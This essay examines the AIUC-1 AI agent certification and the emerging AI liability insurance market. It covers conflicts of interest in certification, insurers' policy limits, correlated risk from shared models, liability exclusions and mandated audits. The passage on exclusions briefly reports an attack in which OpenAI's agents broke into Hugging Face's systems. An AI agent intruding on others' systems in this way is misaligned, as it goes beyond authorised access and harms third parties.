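The certificate is less independent than it may look. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors. Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor, collects evidence and writes reports. The company seeking the certificate chooses and hires its auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies also took fees from the companies they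 rated, and their ratings became too generous.

AIUC's founders reply that certifying agents too generously would cost them money, since AIUC would suffer from losses on those agents. The strength of that reply depends on who pays the claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* lists AIUC as a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. Those insurers normally bear most of the losses. Losses would still hurt AIUC because the insurers would stop backing it, but that could take years, while AIUC collects certification fees immediately.

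The company being certified also decides which agent to submit and what counts as an agent, so a buyer has to check that the certificate covers the product on offer. Even if it does, the tests may be out of date, because AIUC retests each quarter and Vercel's customers typically move to new models faster than that. A certified product could run for two months on a model that nobody had tested in it.

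In October, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported a joint certification between AIUC and the AICPA, a more established American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. If the AICPA takes over some of the rule-making, that would answer part of the criticism.

### What insurers will cover

Three specialist products have published limits, the most the insurer will pay.

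| Seller | What the policy covers | Basis for judging the risk | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | Agreed accuracy thresholds | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | False or harmful outputs, agents' mistakes, leaked data | Independent evaluation of the customer's system | $25 million |
| Testudo | Harm caused by generative AI | Model provider, use and type of business | $9.25 million |

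The Munich Re limit comes from *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. The Testudo limit comes from Atrium, one of the insurers behind it. Armilla AI (2026) says it has carried out more than 500 evaluations and includes a certification in every policy, but its announcement doesn't give a price or the number of policies sold. From January 2027, Cowbell will also sell a policy to small American companies. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy could cover runaway AI bills as well as lawsuits.

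Testudo comes closest to a case where the choice of model changes the premium. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that it can give a quote within an hour based on "high-level factors about your base model provider", the customer's business and its use of AI. He didn't say which labs' models lower the price, or by how much.

A lower premium for one lab's model wouldn't necessarily reward safety research, either. Testudo looks for risk by scanning American lawsuits, and those against AI labs include copyright cases. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. An insurer that judged labs by their court records could rate Anthropic badly even if its models made the fewest mistakes.

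Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the broker Aon that over 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes it. A company with silent cover pays the same premium whichever AI model it uses, and has little reason to buy a specialist policy as well. Econofact notes that many of the new AI policies cover risks that existing insurance may already include.

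That could change if ordinary insurers withdraw. Ross reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG said it had no plans to apply its own exclusions. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the optional exclusions that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, added in January 2026. AIG and Chubb can now use them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

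Armilla presents the withdrawal as a reason to buy its policy, so it has an interest in making the gap look wide. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, finds that insurers have not yet widely adopted AI exclusions in cyber policies. It discusses the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A victim's ordinary cyber policy may well cover the losses from such an attack. The company that ran the agents is less likely to be covered, because its policy may require a wrongful act by a person or a failure in its own systems.

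### One model, many claims

Widely used models are hard to insure because a single fault can cause claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance each year of a $5 million claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer should expect about 100 a year, or $500 million, and will rarely see fewer than 70 or more than 130. If all 10,000 companies use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the expected loss is still $500 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other.

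An insurer charging about $80,000 a customer could not keep $50 billion ready for claims. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a failure in a shared model. Winning customers through safety therefore makes a lab's model harder to insure. Those customers might make fewer claims on average and still pay a high loading, the part of a premium above expected claims.

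The labs have a similar problem with their own insurance. Lewin-Smith says the largest would buy billions of dollars of cover, but at this scale "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". AIUC estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, in a report described in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Munich Re's $50 million limit is about 0.05% of that.

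Liability insurance can put a price on some harm to outsiders because it pays the people who sue, so it covers externalities better than ordinary buyers' self-interest does. But it covers only harm that a court would make the policyholder pay for, and only up to the policy's limit. A lab that halved the chance of a $100 billion disaster would save its insurer very little if the policy's limit were $50 million.

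### Audits by law and by pledge

Governments and the labs themselves are creating work for auditors that doesn't depend on what buyers want. Connecticut's HB 5222, signed in June 2026, sets up a pilot programme for independent organisations to check AI systems against the state's safety and governance goals. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California's approach, a registry of auditors, affects who does such work rather than how much there is. If registration were hard to get, registered auditors could charge more.

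In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could give the accord force. He said an insurer might in some circumstances use a safety problem reported under the accord to deny directors' and officers' cover, which protects executives from personal liability.

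Such a threat could make executives fix problems sooner, but it could also make them reluctant to have the problems written down. Insurance applications raise the same worry. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), a Help Net Security interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, reports that underwriters now ask AI companies for bias tests, evaluation results and model cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. Halbreich explains that an insurer can later treat such answers as promises and use them to refuse a claim. A careful lab that publishes more therefore gives insurers more statements to dispute.

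### Who earns the money

In the invented example, the company saves $80,000 a year by moving to a certified safer model, so the developer could charge up to that much extra. If the certificate costs the developer $250,000 a year and the developer has 100 such customers, it costs $2,500 per customer. As with any safety premium, though, the developer loses most of that extra revenue once a second lab has the certificate, and the auditor then collects fees from both labs.

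The insurer's loading falls from $60,000 to $30,000 when a customer chooses the safer model, so it gains from better models only if lower premiums bring in enough new customers or if it can predict claims more accurately than its competitors. It has a stronger interest in measuring risk well than in which lab has the safest model.

An audit that every lab must buy gives no lab an advantage over the others, but it may narrow the cost gap between careful and careless labs, as the EU's Code of Practice may.

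AIUC-1 certifies the finished agent, so the commercial benefit goes first to agent makers such as ElevenLabs or Lovable rather than to the lab that supplies the model. The lab gains if an agent passes with its model and fails with a cheaper one. But the agent maker could also keep the cheaper model and add guardrails until the agent passes, and the certificate would then help sell the guardrails.

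People at the labs may also profit from certification as investors. Fortune (2025) lists Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, among AIUC's early individual investors. If certification becomes a large business, Mann would share in the profit even if Anthropic never charged more for its tokens because of it.
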